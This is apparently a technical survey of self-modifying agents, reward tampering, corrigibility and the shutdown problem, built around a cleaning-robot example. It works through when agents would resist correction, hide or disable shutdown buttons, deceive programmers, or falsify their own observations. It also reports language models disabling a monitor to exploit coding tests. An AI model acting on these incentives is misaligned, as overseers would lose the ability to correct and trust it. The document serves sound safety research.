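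### Ignorant agents don't care either way

Theorem 15 compares two policies that are identical except that, after one particular history, they make different modifications to the agent. The ignorant agent assigns them the same value because its beliefs and utility function do not depend on modifications, and it expects its present policy to choose the later actions in both cases. It therefore predicts the same events, with the same probabilities and scores, under either policy.

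An indifferent agent is dangerous because it may break the tie in any way. The ignorant robot values both options at 8, so its choice is arbitrary, and it may pick the one that makes it stop cleaning for good. This is an extreme version of the error made by the pet-finding robot that valued looking first at 7.4 because it ignored the risk of scrambling its own program.

Everitt and colleagues say that agents with a dualistic world view, in which actions can never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant in this sense. But an agent whose world model represents self-modification correctly could still rank its plans with the ignorant formula, which does not use that part of the model.

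### Realistic agents make only harmless changes

Theorem 16 covers a realistic agent whose initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal. However many times the agent has rewritten itself by step $t$, the action it takes at that step is as good, by the original function $u_1$, as the one $\pi_1$ would have taken.

The proof is by induction. The initial policy chooses the first action, and by assumption it chooses optimally. Now suppose that the policy at step $t$ also acts optimally, but is about to install a successor that would respond badly to some percept (an observation together with any reward). The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so this one bad response lowers the plan's expected score. Installing $\pi_1$ instead would have avoided the loss, which contradicts the supposition that the policy at step $t$ acts optimally. So the successor must act optimally too, and the same reasoning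 applies to each later successor.

The utility function doesn't have to penalise self-modification for this to work. A designer could add such a penalty, but it would also deter useful changes, such as one that speeds up the agent's computations without changing its behaviour. Writing a penalty that allows only those changes might be hard.

Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological". They measure performance by the expected $u_1$-utility of the agent's actual behaviour, which is exactly what a realistic agent is defined to maximise.

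The theorem is nearly a tautology, but the induction does add something. The initial policy chooses only the first action. After that, each policy hands over to a successor, and it isn't obvious in advance that small losses can't add up over a long chain of handovers. The theorem rules this out for agents that always choose optimally. It doesn't establish whether a particular machine ranks its plans with the realistic formula. The difficulty remains in building an agent that does, and in writing $u_1$, because the agent will go on maximising $u_1$ even if it is a bad function.

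A realistic agent also has no reason to keep any part of itself that doesn't help with $u_1$. Designers often make a learning agent act at random occasionally so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that these random actions typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove them. Suppose the cleaning robot acts at random 5% of the time, and a random step earns 0.2 instead of 0.8. It then averages 0.77 a step, or 7.7 in total. If it removes the randomness from the next step onwards, it expects $0.77+0.9\times8=7.97$, so it removes it. The robot calculates these expectations from its own beliefs, which may contain the errors that the random actions were meant to correct.

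### Hibbard's proposition and the Gödel machine

Hibbard proved a similar result in 2012. His agent also chooses an action and its next policy together, and it values each pair by working out what the successor would go on to do, which makes it realistic in the later terminology. Proposition 4 shows that this agent always chooses itself as its successor. If a rival policy were strictly better, it would have to be strictly better after at least one possible observation. But after any observation, the original policy chooses the best available pair of action and successor, including any pair the rival might choose, so the rival can't do better.

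The proposition relies on a rule for ties, since Hibbard's agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He thinks this is reasonable because self-modification without gain would be wasted effort. Without the rule, the result shows only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, which Everitt and colleagues point out is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant robot that always keeps its function gets 8, the best total it can see, so its policy is optimal. But a policy that wrecks the robot also gets 8 by the same calculation, so it is optimal too.

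Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. Such an agent might rewrite its code for no reason, but only into code that acts equally well.

Hibbard argues that Proposition 4 doesn't prevent an agent from improving its beliefs, even though changing them is also a kind of self-modification. On his account, an agent can't assess a better predictive model by looking forward with its old one. It has to check which model better fits its history, and the planning framework already includes that kind of learning.

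Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a related design, can rewrite any part of its own source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that any rewrite of the utility function must first be provably "useful according to the present utility function". The machine judges changes by the same standard as the realistic agent, but also requires proof. If its assumptions are correct, it can't prove that a replacement worth 1.7 is an improvement when keeping the current function is worth 8. It will also pass up changes that are probably good if it can't prove that they are.

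Requiring proof also creates difficulties. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment, and so has to convince itself that they will behave well. In the paper's logical model, one natural setup prevents the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites, because the successor would act on whatever it can prove, and a consistent formal system generally can't establish that everything it proves is true. If the designer loosens the requirement naively, the agent can put off an important task forever, because each version trusts the next to do it.

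### When others can read the function

Theorem 16 assumes that beliefs and utilities are "modification-independent", meaning that the robot's choice of function can affect the world only through the robot's actions, and that the function doesn't score modifications themselves. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, but it excludes some of the most interesting cases.

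Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, describe an agent that resembles AIXI but can modify its own code. The environment can't write to that code, but it can read it, and so can reward the agent for changing its code. In what they call the Simpleton Gambit, a utility maximiser accepts a kind of self-destruction in exchange for reward. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry describes it, the agent can get a larger reward than anything else would bring, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything from then on except some default action.

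Suppose the environment will give a reward of 1 at every step to a robot that has turned itself into a simpleton, and the robot's current function returns the latest reward. With the numbers used above, accepting is worth $0.8+0.9\times10=9.8$, compared with 8 for carrying on. The realistic agent, judging by its current function throughout, takes the offer. The premise that the replacement leads to a future that scores worse is false here. If the robot's function scored pictures of the room instead of rewards, the robot would accept only if doing so led to clean rooms.

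Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because the utility function is a physical object:

- The function might refer to itself. His example is an agent whose utility is the total future time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. The best thing it can do is overwrite the function. He calls this case very obscure, and doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent.
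- The function might take up a lot of storage. An agent could then delete parts that it never expects to use, which he also thinks unlikely.
- The agent might be in a conflict where a visible change of goals deters an opponent. Omohundro credits this one to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting.

In the deterrence case, suppose a blackmailer plans to extort 0.3 a step from the robot, starting at the next step, which would leave it with 0.5 a step. If the robot keeps its function, it expects $0.8+0.9\times5=5.3$. It could instead install a function that values retaliation at any cost and show the blackmailer that it has done so. If the blackmailer gives up and the robot otherwise cleans as before, it keeps its full 8. But if the threat comes anyway, the new function will make the robot retaliate even where retaliation is wasteful by the old function's measure.

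*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, adds cases where the agent is in a weak position. A very poor system might accept money to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Suppose the cleaning robot can't pay its electricity bill and will stop working after the current step, so keeping its function is worth only 0.8. A marketer offers to pay the bill if the robot accepts a function that has it spend half its time on advertising. If the robot would still earn 0.4 a step by its old function, the offer is worth $0.8+0.9\times4=4.4$ by that function, so a robot using it to judge the offer would accept.

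The same text calls such situations rare and artificial, which may be too confident. Opponents can't easily check what a person values, but they might be able to read a program, and an agent that can prove what its goals are has something to bargain with. How rare these cases are depends on who else is around and what they can inspect, so we can't settle it with an argument about a solitary agent.

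### When the agent misjudges a change

Everitt and colleagues also assume that their agents know exactly what each modification will do. They describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn the consequences.

According to LessWrong's entry, an agent that wrongly believes it is facing the Simpleton Gambit, and accepts, ends up with a very low payoff because it can no longer act. Suppose the robot is 85% sure that the reward is real, and accepting a false offer would give it nothing after the current step. Accepting is then worth $0.8+0.9\times0.85\times10=8.45$, still more than 8, so it accepts. If the offer is false, the robot gets a total of 0.8 and can't reverse the decision, whereas most bad choices about where to vacuum can be corrected the next day.

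*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that the harmlessness result doesn't hold for agents with bounded rationality, which don't always take the optimal action. The performance of such an agent can deteriorate exponentially once it can modify itself.

Discounting can lead a slightly careless robot to replace itself with one that eventually stops working. Suppose a realistic robot accepts any plan whose value is within 0.1 of the best, and one available successor would clean normally for the first 42 steps and then do nothing useful. The loss, as seen from the present, is $8\times0.9^{42}$, or about 0.096, so the robot may install it. An equally careless robot that couldn't modify itself would re-evaluate its plan at step 43, see that doing nothing from then on would lose 8 in value, and keep cleaning. The modified robot doesn't recover in this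 way because it has replaced the policy that would have re-evaluated the plan.

### Unreached histories and outside edits

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee is also "on-policy", meaning that it covers only histories the agent's own choices can lead to. A successor could clean perfectly in all of those and still contain a rule that it should smash the windows on any day after it has rung the doorbell, provided it would never choose to ring the doorbell. This successor loses no value under the realistic formula because the rule never operates. Everitt and colleagues say that such rules should never affect the agent's behaviour. This is correct in the model, but a faulty motor might make a physical robot hit the doorbell, and the rule would then take effect.

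Finally, the theorems assume that nobody except the agent changes the agent. A footnote in the paper notes that the model leaves out, for example, the agent's creator, who might want to change the function back. Hibbard's proposition similarly requires that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau lift this restriction and let the environment do both. This makes the agent mortal, because something outside it can overwrite its code. In 2012 Orseau and Ring went further, with a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits its time and space. Such an agent has to consider that other people may change its future versions before it does. A cleaning robot's owner, for instance, may well have the password, and a robot that can foresee the effects of its own edits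 can also foresee the effects of the owner's.

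## Foreseen changes and human correction

The cleaning robot's owner finds a mistake in its utility function. The function rewards pictures of a bare floor, so the robot has been throwing away everything it finds there, including letters. The owner wants to install a corrected function overnight. The corrected robot would leave letters alone and would score only 0.3 a step under the old function, instead of 0.8. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the realistic robot values accepting the correction at 0.8 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.5 and avoiding it at 8. It would therefore accept any loss of less than 4.5 in utility to prevent the correction.

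The same reasoning stopped the robot from giving itself an easy function, and it applies no matter who makes the edit or why. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent that maximises $U$ still rates a switch to $U^*$ by $U$, even after it learns that its programmers intended $U^*$. It may then have a reason to deceive them about which function it has.

### Causal influence diagrams

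*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces this incentive with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

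An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and its reward would rise as a result. In a diagram, influencing $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee the goal, because the decision may turn out to have no effect on the reward through it.

A small diagram can show box tampering with an action $A_1$, the next state of the world $S_2$, the next reward $R_2$, and a parameter $\Theta_2$ that fixes which function the reward box will compute at step 2. The agent earns reward by doing its task through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. A reward-output maximiser can also earn reward by changing the box, through the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$.

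Current-reward-function optimisation removes the second path. At step $k$, the agent stops maximising the first of these sums and maximises the second:

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

This is the earlier change from $B_t$ to $B_1$, applied to states of the world instead of pictures. In the diagram, $R_2$ now has an arrow from $\Theta_1$ instead of $\Theta_2$, and the agent can't affect $\Theta_1$ because its value was settled before the agent chose $A_1$.

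The problem returns in a longer diagram with a second action $A_2$, a state $S_3$ and a reward $R_3$. The agent will choose $A_2$ with whatever function it has by then, which creates the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. The first action can now affect the last reward by changing what the agent later tries to do.

### Planning for the change or ignoring it

A current-reward-function agent may undo its own earlier work when its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI, and distinguish two ways of planning for it.

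*TI-considering* agents are essentially the realistic agents of the previous section, which foresee that their later selves will follow whatever function they have then. *TI-ignoring* agents are essentially the ignorant agents of that section, which plan as if they will choose every later action using their present function.

The TI-considering agent has the long path in its diagram, so it may have a reason to influence its later function. Everitt and colleagues argue that its only reason to do so is to preserve the function, provided the modification-independence assumption behind Theorem 16 holds. They state that this also requires the function to carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might edit its function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

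The TI-ignoring agent plans without the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$. It has no instrumental goal to influence its later function because no path leads from that function to its reward. This holds without the assumption about information. The robot that throws away letters would expect a reward of 8 whether or not its owner corrected it, so it wouldn't give up even 0.01 to stop the correction.

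The robot also wouldn't give up 0.01 to prevent an accident. If a shortcut past a strong magnet saved a little time but scrambled the memory that holds its function, the robot would take it. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues counted the ignorant value function as faulty for this kind of reason. The 2021 paper presents the same indifference as a design option, with the choice depending on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its function from accidents or to let the user change it.

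### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid where an agent pushes objects by walking into them. The goal area is in the top right corner. The agent starts in the top row, with a wall on its right and the user on the tile directly below it. One diamond and two rocks are further down, and two tiles at the lower left control the reward function.

At each step, the reward is

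$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designer wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a rock worth +1 and a diamond worth −1. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both values. If it steps on a control tile, the value of the corresponding object flips between −1 and +1.

| In the goal area | Initial function | After the user's correction | Both values at +1 |
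|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond and two rocks | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The ordinary reward maximiser sets both values to +1 and collects everything. It can do this by avoiding the user and stepping once on the diamond's control tile.

The TI-considering agent does not use the control tiles. If it made diamonds worth +1, its later self would bring in the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1. It also walks around the user's tile for the same reason, so it gathers rocks and permanently keeps the wrong reward function.

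The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to collect rocks. The shortest path is straight down, and walking around the user would take two extra moves and gain it nothing. It steps on the user's tile, receives the correction, and from then on gathers the diamond as intended.

This success depends partly on the layout. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't look for correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep collecting rocks. If a control tile lay on its shortest route, it would step on that as readily as on the user's tile. The correction may also come late, and the agent might then have to push out rocks it has already delivered to make room for the diamond.

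### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the fault. When it builds new systems or modifies itself, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

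Designers could add penalties for deception and for blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, so it would search for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want an agent that has no reason to search for such methods.

To make the question precise, they study a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function should meet five conditions:

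1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises the normal function $U_N$.

The obvious approach is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and a shutdown function $U_S$ if somebody does. The agent's behaviour then depends on how much shutting down is worth. Suppose an uninterrupted run is worth 8 to the cleaning robot, and its owner will press the button with probability 0.5. The robot could hide the button, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or misbehave to provoke a press, which raises it to 0.9. Either action reduces the value of an uninterrupted run from 8 to 7.

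| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 8.3 | 18.7 |

Only the middle setting works, and only while an uninterrupted run is worth 8. If the robot finds a better mop that raises this value to 12, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and hiding it is worth 10.7. The designer would have to keep adjusting the value of shutdown as the robot's prospects changed.

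### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a way to make the adjustment automatic. He imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would seize the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to seize it.

His method is to pick an event that will trigger the explosion and correct the AI's utility in the worlds where that event happens. The correction subtracts the average utility of the explosion worlds from the utility of each one, then adds the average utility of worlds with the same past but no explosion. This makes the two averages equal, and the designer doesn't have to understand the original utility function to do it.

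Soares and colleagues adapt the method to the button. After a press, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a compensation

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]$$

where $a_1$ is its first action. The compensation makes the two cases equal in expected value, whatever $a_1$ is. In the robot's case, leaving the button alone is now worth 8 and either trick is worth 7. With the better mop, these become 12 and 11. The robot still shuts down after a press because the compensation no longer depends on anything it does, so $U_S$ alone decides its last action.

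Until the button's state is known, the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. The TI-ignoring agent also plans as if no correction were coming, but it does so by leaving the change out of its plans rather than through compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list such a "seamless transition" between reward functions as one of three aims of indifference methods. The other two are making an agent act as if some event could never happen, and making its reward depend on an event without giving it a reason to influence that event.

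### Arranging to be switched off after bad luck

The compensation can give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. Suppose it instead builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5.

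The coin still lands tails half the time. In Armstrong's original proposal, the trigger was ideally a quantum measurement, which the agent couldn't tie to a coin toss. But people respond to what the agent does, so an agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing damage after every piece of bad luck to make somebody shut it down. The TI-ignoring agent avoids this particular mistake. It ignores the effect of a correction on its later choices but still allows for worlds where a correction happens, so the arm leaves its estimate at 5.

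One response is to base the reward on an event that the agent can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that is meant to hand out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for selling drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everybody a wristband. Their fix is to reward sales according to who *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked every visitor's identity card. But they note that this kind of fix is no use to people who want actual control over the agent, since the reward depends on a hypothetical event and not on what anybody does.

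### Keeping the button in working order

The harder failure to fix concerns the button itself. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop when somebody presses the button lowers $U_N$ by 0.01, and that omitting this feature lowers $U_S$ by 1,000 if somebody presses the button. The agent omits the feature because the compensation offsets the whole loss of 1,000, so only the 0.01 reduction in $U_N$ affects its choice.

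An indifferent cleaning robot would likewise use no resources to repair a frayed wire to its button. It has no objection to a working button, but it would sell the wire for copper if the money helped with cleaning. Yet Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* lists three requirements, the first of which is that the agent preserve the switch. The second is that it not prevent the switch from being used, and the third is that it not cause the switch to be used.

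Soares and colleagues find a conflict between their fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until somebody presses the button can't spend resources on the button, because a $U_N$-maximiser wouldn't. The designer has to accept some loss of performance, but it isn't clear how much. An agent that protected the button above everything else might spend its time checking the wire over and over.

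*Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit to Taylor, gives the agent a reason to prepare. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid do(\text{no request})]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid do(\text{request})]$$

where $R^N$ and $R^S$ are the normal and shutdown utilities. The $do$ means that the agent imagines somebody setting the request from outside, regardless of what it did earlier. The agent on the building site now counts the loss of 1,000 in full and spends the 0.01. It also has no use for the arm, since fixing the button from outside doesn't change the odds of the coin.

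The agent still has no reason to tell people what they need to know to make a good decision. Carey and Everitt therefore require it not only to obey, but also to ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. It must also keep shutdown from causing harm, so that it can't make itself indispensable. They find that none of the earlier proposals guarantees all of this. Their own algorithm does, by imposing the requirements as constraints, but defining those constraints requires the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function would have much less need for a way to correct the agent.

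### Recent proposals

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first lets the agent refuse any update without losing reward, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to block updates another way. Hudson then rewards each action as if the agent had refused the update, and adds a small bonus for accepting it.

Suppose an agent in a grid may receive a shutdown request on its way to a target. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests, and a detour to disable the signal is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, taking the direct route and accepting requests is worth 10.1, compared with 10 for refusing and 9.1 for the detour. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it doesn't matter that accepting may prevent it from reaching the target. Hudson proves that, under fairly general conditions, the transformed goal does not reduce performance before the first request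 arrives.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. On average, they disabled the monitor in 73.4% of runs when told that they could, and in 1.0% when given the transformed goal. This is evidence that the models can follow such a goal when the prompt states it. Hudson leaves training language models on the goal to later work.

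The frayed wire remains a problem because the transformed goal ranks actions by their value when the agent refuses updates, and selling the wire adds to that value. Hudson warns that designers must make sure disrupting the update channel reduces the agent's value at least slightly, but here the robot can sell the wire at a profit. An extension penalises the creation of agents that resist correction, but it assumes that the designer can list the actions that create them.

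Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the switch its own value. He first argues that no single reward signal can meet all five conditions in every environment that offers shutdown, a way to rewrite the reward, and catastrophes that the reward fails to penalise. Only an agent that counts the altered rewards would be tempted to rewrite the reward, so judging by the current function would remove that part of the difficulty, but the agent would still prefer a catastrophe with positive reward to a shutdown worth 0.

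His alternative ranks five separate utilities, with deference to the human first, access to the switch second and the ordinary task last. The second utility penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, and its weight is large enough that no gain on the task can make up for the penalty. A robot with these priorities would not sell the wire. But in the single-step version the penalty applies to changes in either direction, so repairing a dead switch incurs the same penalty as breaking a working one.

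*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets a weaker requirement, that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It allows the agent to encourage a request when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. It leaves out of scope the further demands that an agent repair and preserve safety measures. An agent could therefore meet the requirement about requests while the channel that carries them gradually stopped working.

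## Agents that can falsify their own observations

The reward box depends on a channel too, because its only information about the room comes from the camera's pictures. The robot can change those pictures without opening the casing.

Suppose the cleaning robot spends day 1 taping a photograph of a clean room over its camera and idles for the other nine days. The reward box still works as its designer built it. It outputs 0 for the dirty picture on day 1 and 1 for the photograph on each of the other nine days, so the plan scores 9, while ten days of honest work still score 8. The observation-utility maximiser had no reason to tamper with the box, but it chooses this plan because today's box gives the pictures it predicts a higher score.

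Judging plans by the current function doesn't prevent taping, because the photograph satisfies that function. Taping scores higher than not taping whenever the robot has more than five days left to run. The threshold is the same as for rewiring, but this time robots of both designs will do it.

A box that takes in more than pictures can avoid this. Suppose it uses the whole record, including the robot's actions, to estimate whether the room was clean each day. The record shows the robot covering its camera and then doing nothing, so the later pictures carry no information about the room, and the box scores the plan 0. In the table, a robot that keeps cleaning with its camera covered succeeds half the time.

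| Plan | Box that reads only pictures | Box that infers the state of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten days | 8 | 8 |
| Tape, then idle | 9 | 0 |
| Tape, then clean blind | 9 | 4.5 |

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau invented the delusion box to study this problem. They split the agent's surroundings into the world itself, called the inner environment, and a box that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a short program to the box, which runs it on the next observation. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

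An agent whose observation contains a reward between 0 and 1 can program the box to replace that reward with 1. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let $P(DB)$ be that probability and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour. As Hibbard sets out the argument, the two choices have these bounds:

$$v_{\text{use}}\ge P(DB)\qquad\qquad v_{\text{refrain}}\le \bar r\,P(DB)+\big(1-P(DB)\big)$$

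The first bound assumes the worst about using the box, namely that the agent gets nothing if there turns out to be no box. The second assumes the best about refraining, namely that the agent gets the full reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box wins even on these assumptions once

$$P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average honest reward of 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. An agent that earns 0.5 honestly starts falsifying its observations at a confidence of about 0.67, and one that earns 0.95 starts at about 0.95. The threshold stays below 1 for any agent that expects less than a perfect reward, and an agent that explores can raise its confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

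These figures are upper limits, and a realistic agent would choose the box at lower probabilities. If honest work earns 0.8 whether or not the box exists, the agent prefers the box once the probability that it exists passes 0.8, instead of 0.83. If the agent can also find out quickly that it was wrong, it needs much less confidence. Suppose the cleaning robot can spend one day trying to set up a box. If the attempt works, the robot collects 9 over the remaining days. If it fails, the robot goes back to work and expects 7.2. The attempt is worth $7.2+1.8\,P(DB)$, which exceeds the 8 expected from working all ten days once the probability passes 0.44.

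### Which agents use it

Ring and Orseau compare a reward-seeking agent with three others, which matter more here because they don't read a reward.

Their goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations first indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to lay a dinner table, which takes four steps, while forging a picture of a laid table with the box takes one. Laying the table is worth $2^{-4}$, and forging the picture is worth $2^{-1}$ times the probability that the box exists, so the agent uses the box if it thinks that probability is more than one-eighth. This threshold falls as the real task takes more steps.

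This agent judges plans by its current function, which doesn't depend on a reward. It therefore belongs in the cell of the earlier table where agents gain nothing from tampering with the reward box, yet it still deceives itself. Ring and Orseau also note that the Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box. The machine requires a proof before it rewrites its own code, but an agent can use the delusion box without rewriting any code.

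The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world surprises it, so it programs the delusion box to output something monotonous. To do this, it only has to learn that its environment contains a delusion box of some kind, which takes fewer mistakes than learning how the whole environment works.

The knowledge-seeking agent prefers improbable histories, so it tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. Suppose it starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, of which 100 include a delusion box. Discovering that the box exists rules out the other 900. The remaining 100 all predict that the box will output whatever the agent told it to, so a forged observation rules out none of them. The agent needs real observations to narrow them down further.

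Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use. They argue this for a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. As with their other results on the box, they don't give a full proof.

Hibbard (2014) adds that the knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if it can't predict its environment and if the programs it can give the box can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. The second condition matters because the agent's only goal is to make its history less probable. If the box could toss fair coins, each toss would halve the history's probability without telling the agent anything about the world.

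Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This would solve the problem, but the agent would no longer have the task as its goal. A knowledge-seeking robot would keep its camera clear, but it would clean up dirt only if doing so was informative. Hibbard similarly objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, and looks for a method that works for the goals people want to give a machine.

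### After the agent has deceived itself

An agent that has forged its observations, like the robot that rewired its box and locked the door, still has to stop people from switching it off. Ring and Orseau study this with their mortal agents, whose programs the environment can overwrite. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a program that does nothing and sets its own reward to 0. An optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box then receives a reward of 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise. An agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code has the same utility, so the two behave identically.

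The reward-seeker can use the box and still see danger approaching, because it needs to forge only the reward and can let the rest of each observation through. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace the whole observation, so they can't see danger approaching. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also find it safer to pursue its goal without the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to stay alive, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

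### Dewey's reply about sensors

Dewey addresses agents that alter their own sensors in a footnote to *Learning What to Value*, where he also explains why the agent keeps its utility function. He says that a well-designed $U$ takes the reliability of the sensors into account. If the agent tampers with a sensor, the interaction history will contain evidence of the tampering, and $U$ will discount that sensor's later reports.

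The reply relies on Dewey's $U$ taking actions as well as observations as input. The function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker takes only observations, so it can't distinguish a forged observation from a real one. $U$ can assign different utilities to the same picture depending on whether the agent mopped or used the tape beforehand.

The LessWrong post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that $U$ still takes only the agent's observations and actions as input. This is true, so two worlds that produce the same history must get the same score. But $U$ can still infer from the history that an observation was falsified, just as a detective can conclude from the evidence that a photograph is a fake. The important question is how good that inference has to be.

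Suppose $U$ only partly discounts the taped camera's evidence, crediting each photographed day with $q$ instead of 0. Taping is then worth $9q$, so the robot tapes if $q$ is above 0.89. But if the robot cleans successfully only 30% of the time, honest work is worth 3 and it tapes if $q$ is above 0.33. The harder the task, the more heavily $U$ has to discount falsified evidence. It also has to do this for every possible trick. A designer might anticipate 999 ways to falsify a picture, but the planner takes the highest-scoring plan it can think of, which may well use a trick the designer missed.

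There is one kind of $U$ that no such trick can exploit. Let $C$ be the event that the room is clean on some given day, and let $U$ be the probability of $C$ given the complete history $h$, calculated with the same beliefs $P$ that the agent uses to plan. The expected score of an action $a$ is then

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\,P(C\mid h)=P(C\mid a)$$

The left side averages $U$ over all the histories that might follow. The right side is the agent's current estimate of how likely the room is to be clean if it takes that action. The two are equal by the rules of probability, because the history already includes the action. An agent with this $U$ can't expect to gain from taping, since it doesn't expect taping to clean anything.

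The equality fails if $U$ and the planner use different beliefs. Suppose the robot discovers after a month that a mirror at a certain angle keeps half the room out of the picture, but the model inside $U$ was built at the factory and doesn't include mirrors. The planner then predicts that the room will be dirty and that $U$ will count it as clean. Dewey's reply is therefore sound for a $U$ that incorporates everything the agent learns, which is hard to design because $U$ has to be written before the agent has learned anything.

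### Scoring the inferred state

Hibbard proposes letting the agent supply the knowledge. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model of them, which he built from observations but which isn't itself an observation. If he watches a film, the false scenes change his model of the story but not his model of the dogs.

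A model-based utility function works in the same way. The agent first spends a training period learning a model of its environment, which can be any program that involves chance and has internal variables. It picks the program $q_0$ that best explains its history, giving shorter programs a head start. It then looks in $q_0$ for the part that matches a specification which the designer wrote in advance. Finally, it scores histories by the state of that part:

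$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal variables. The agent can't see $z$, so it averages the utility over every $z$ that fits what it has seen and done. For the cleaning robot, $z$ would include whether there is dirt on the floor.

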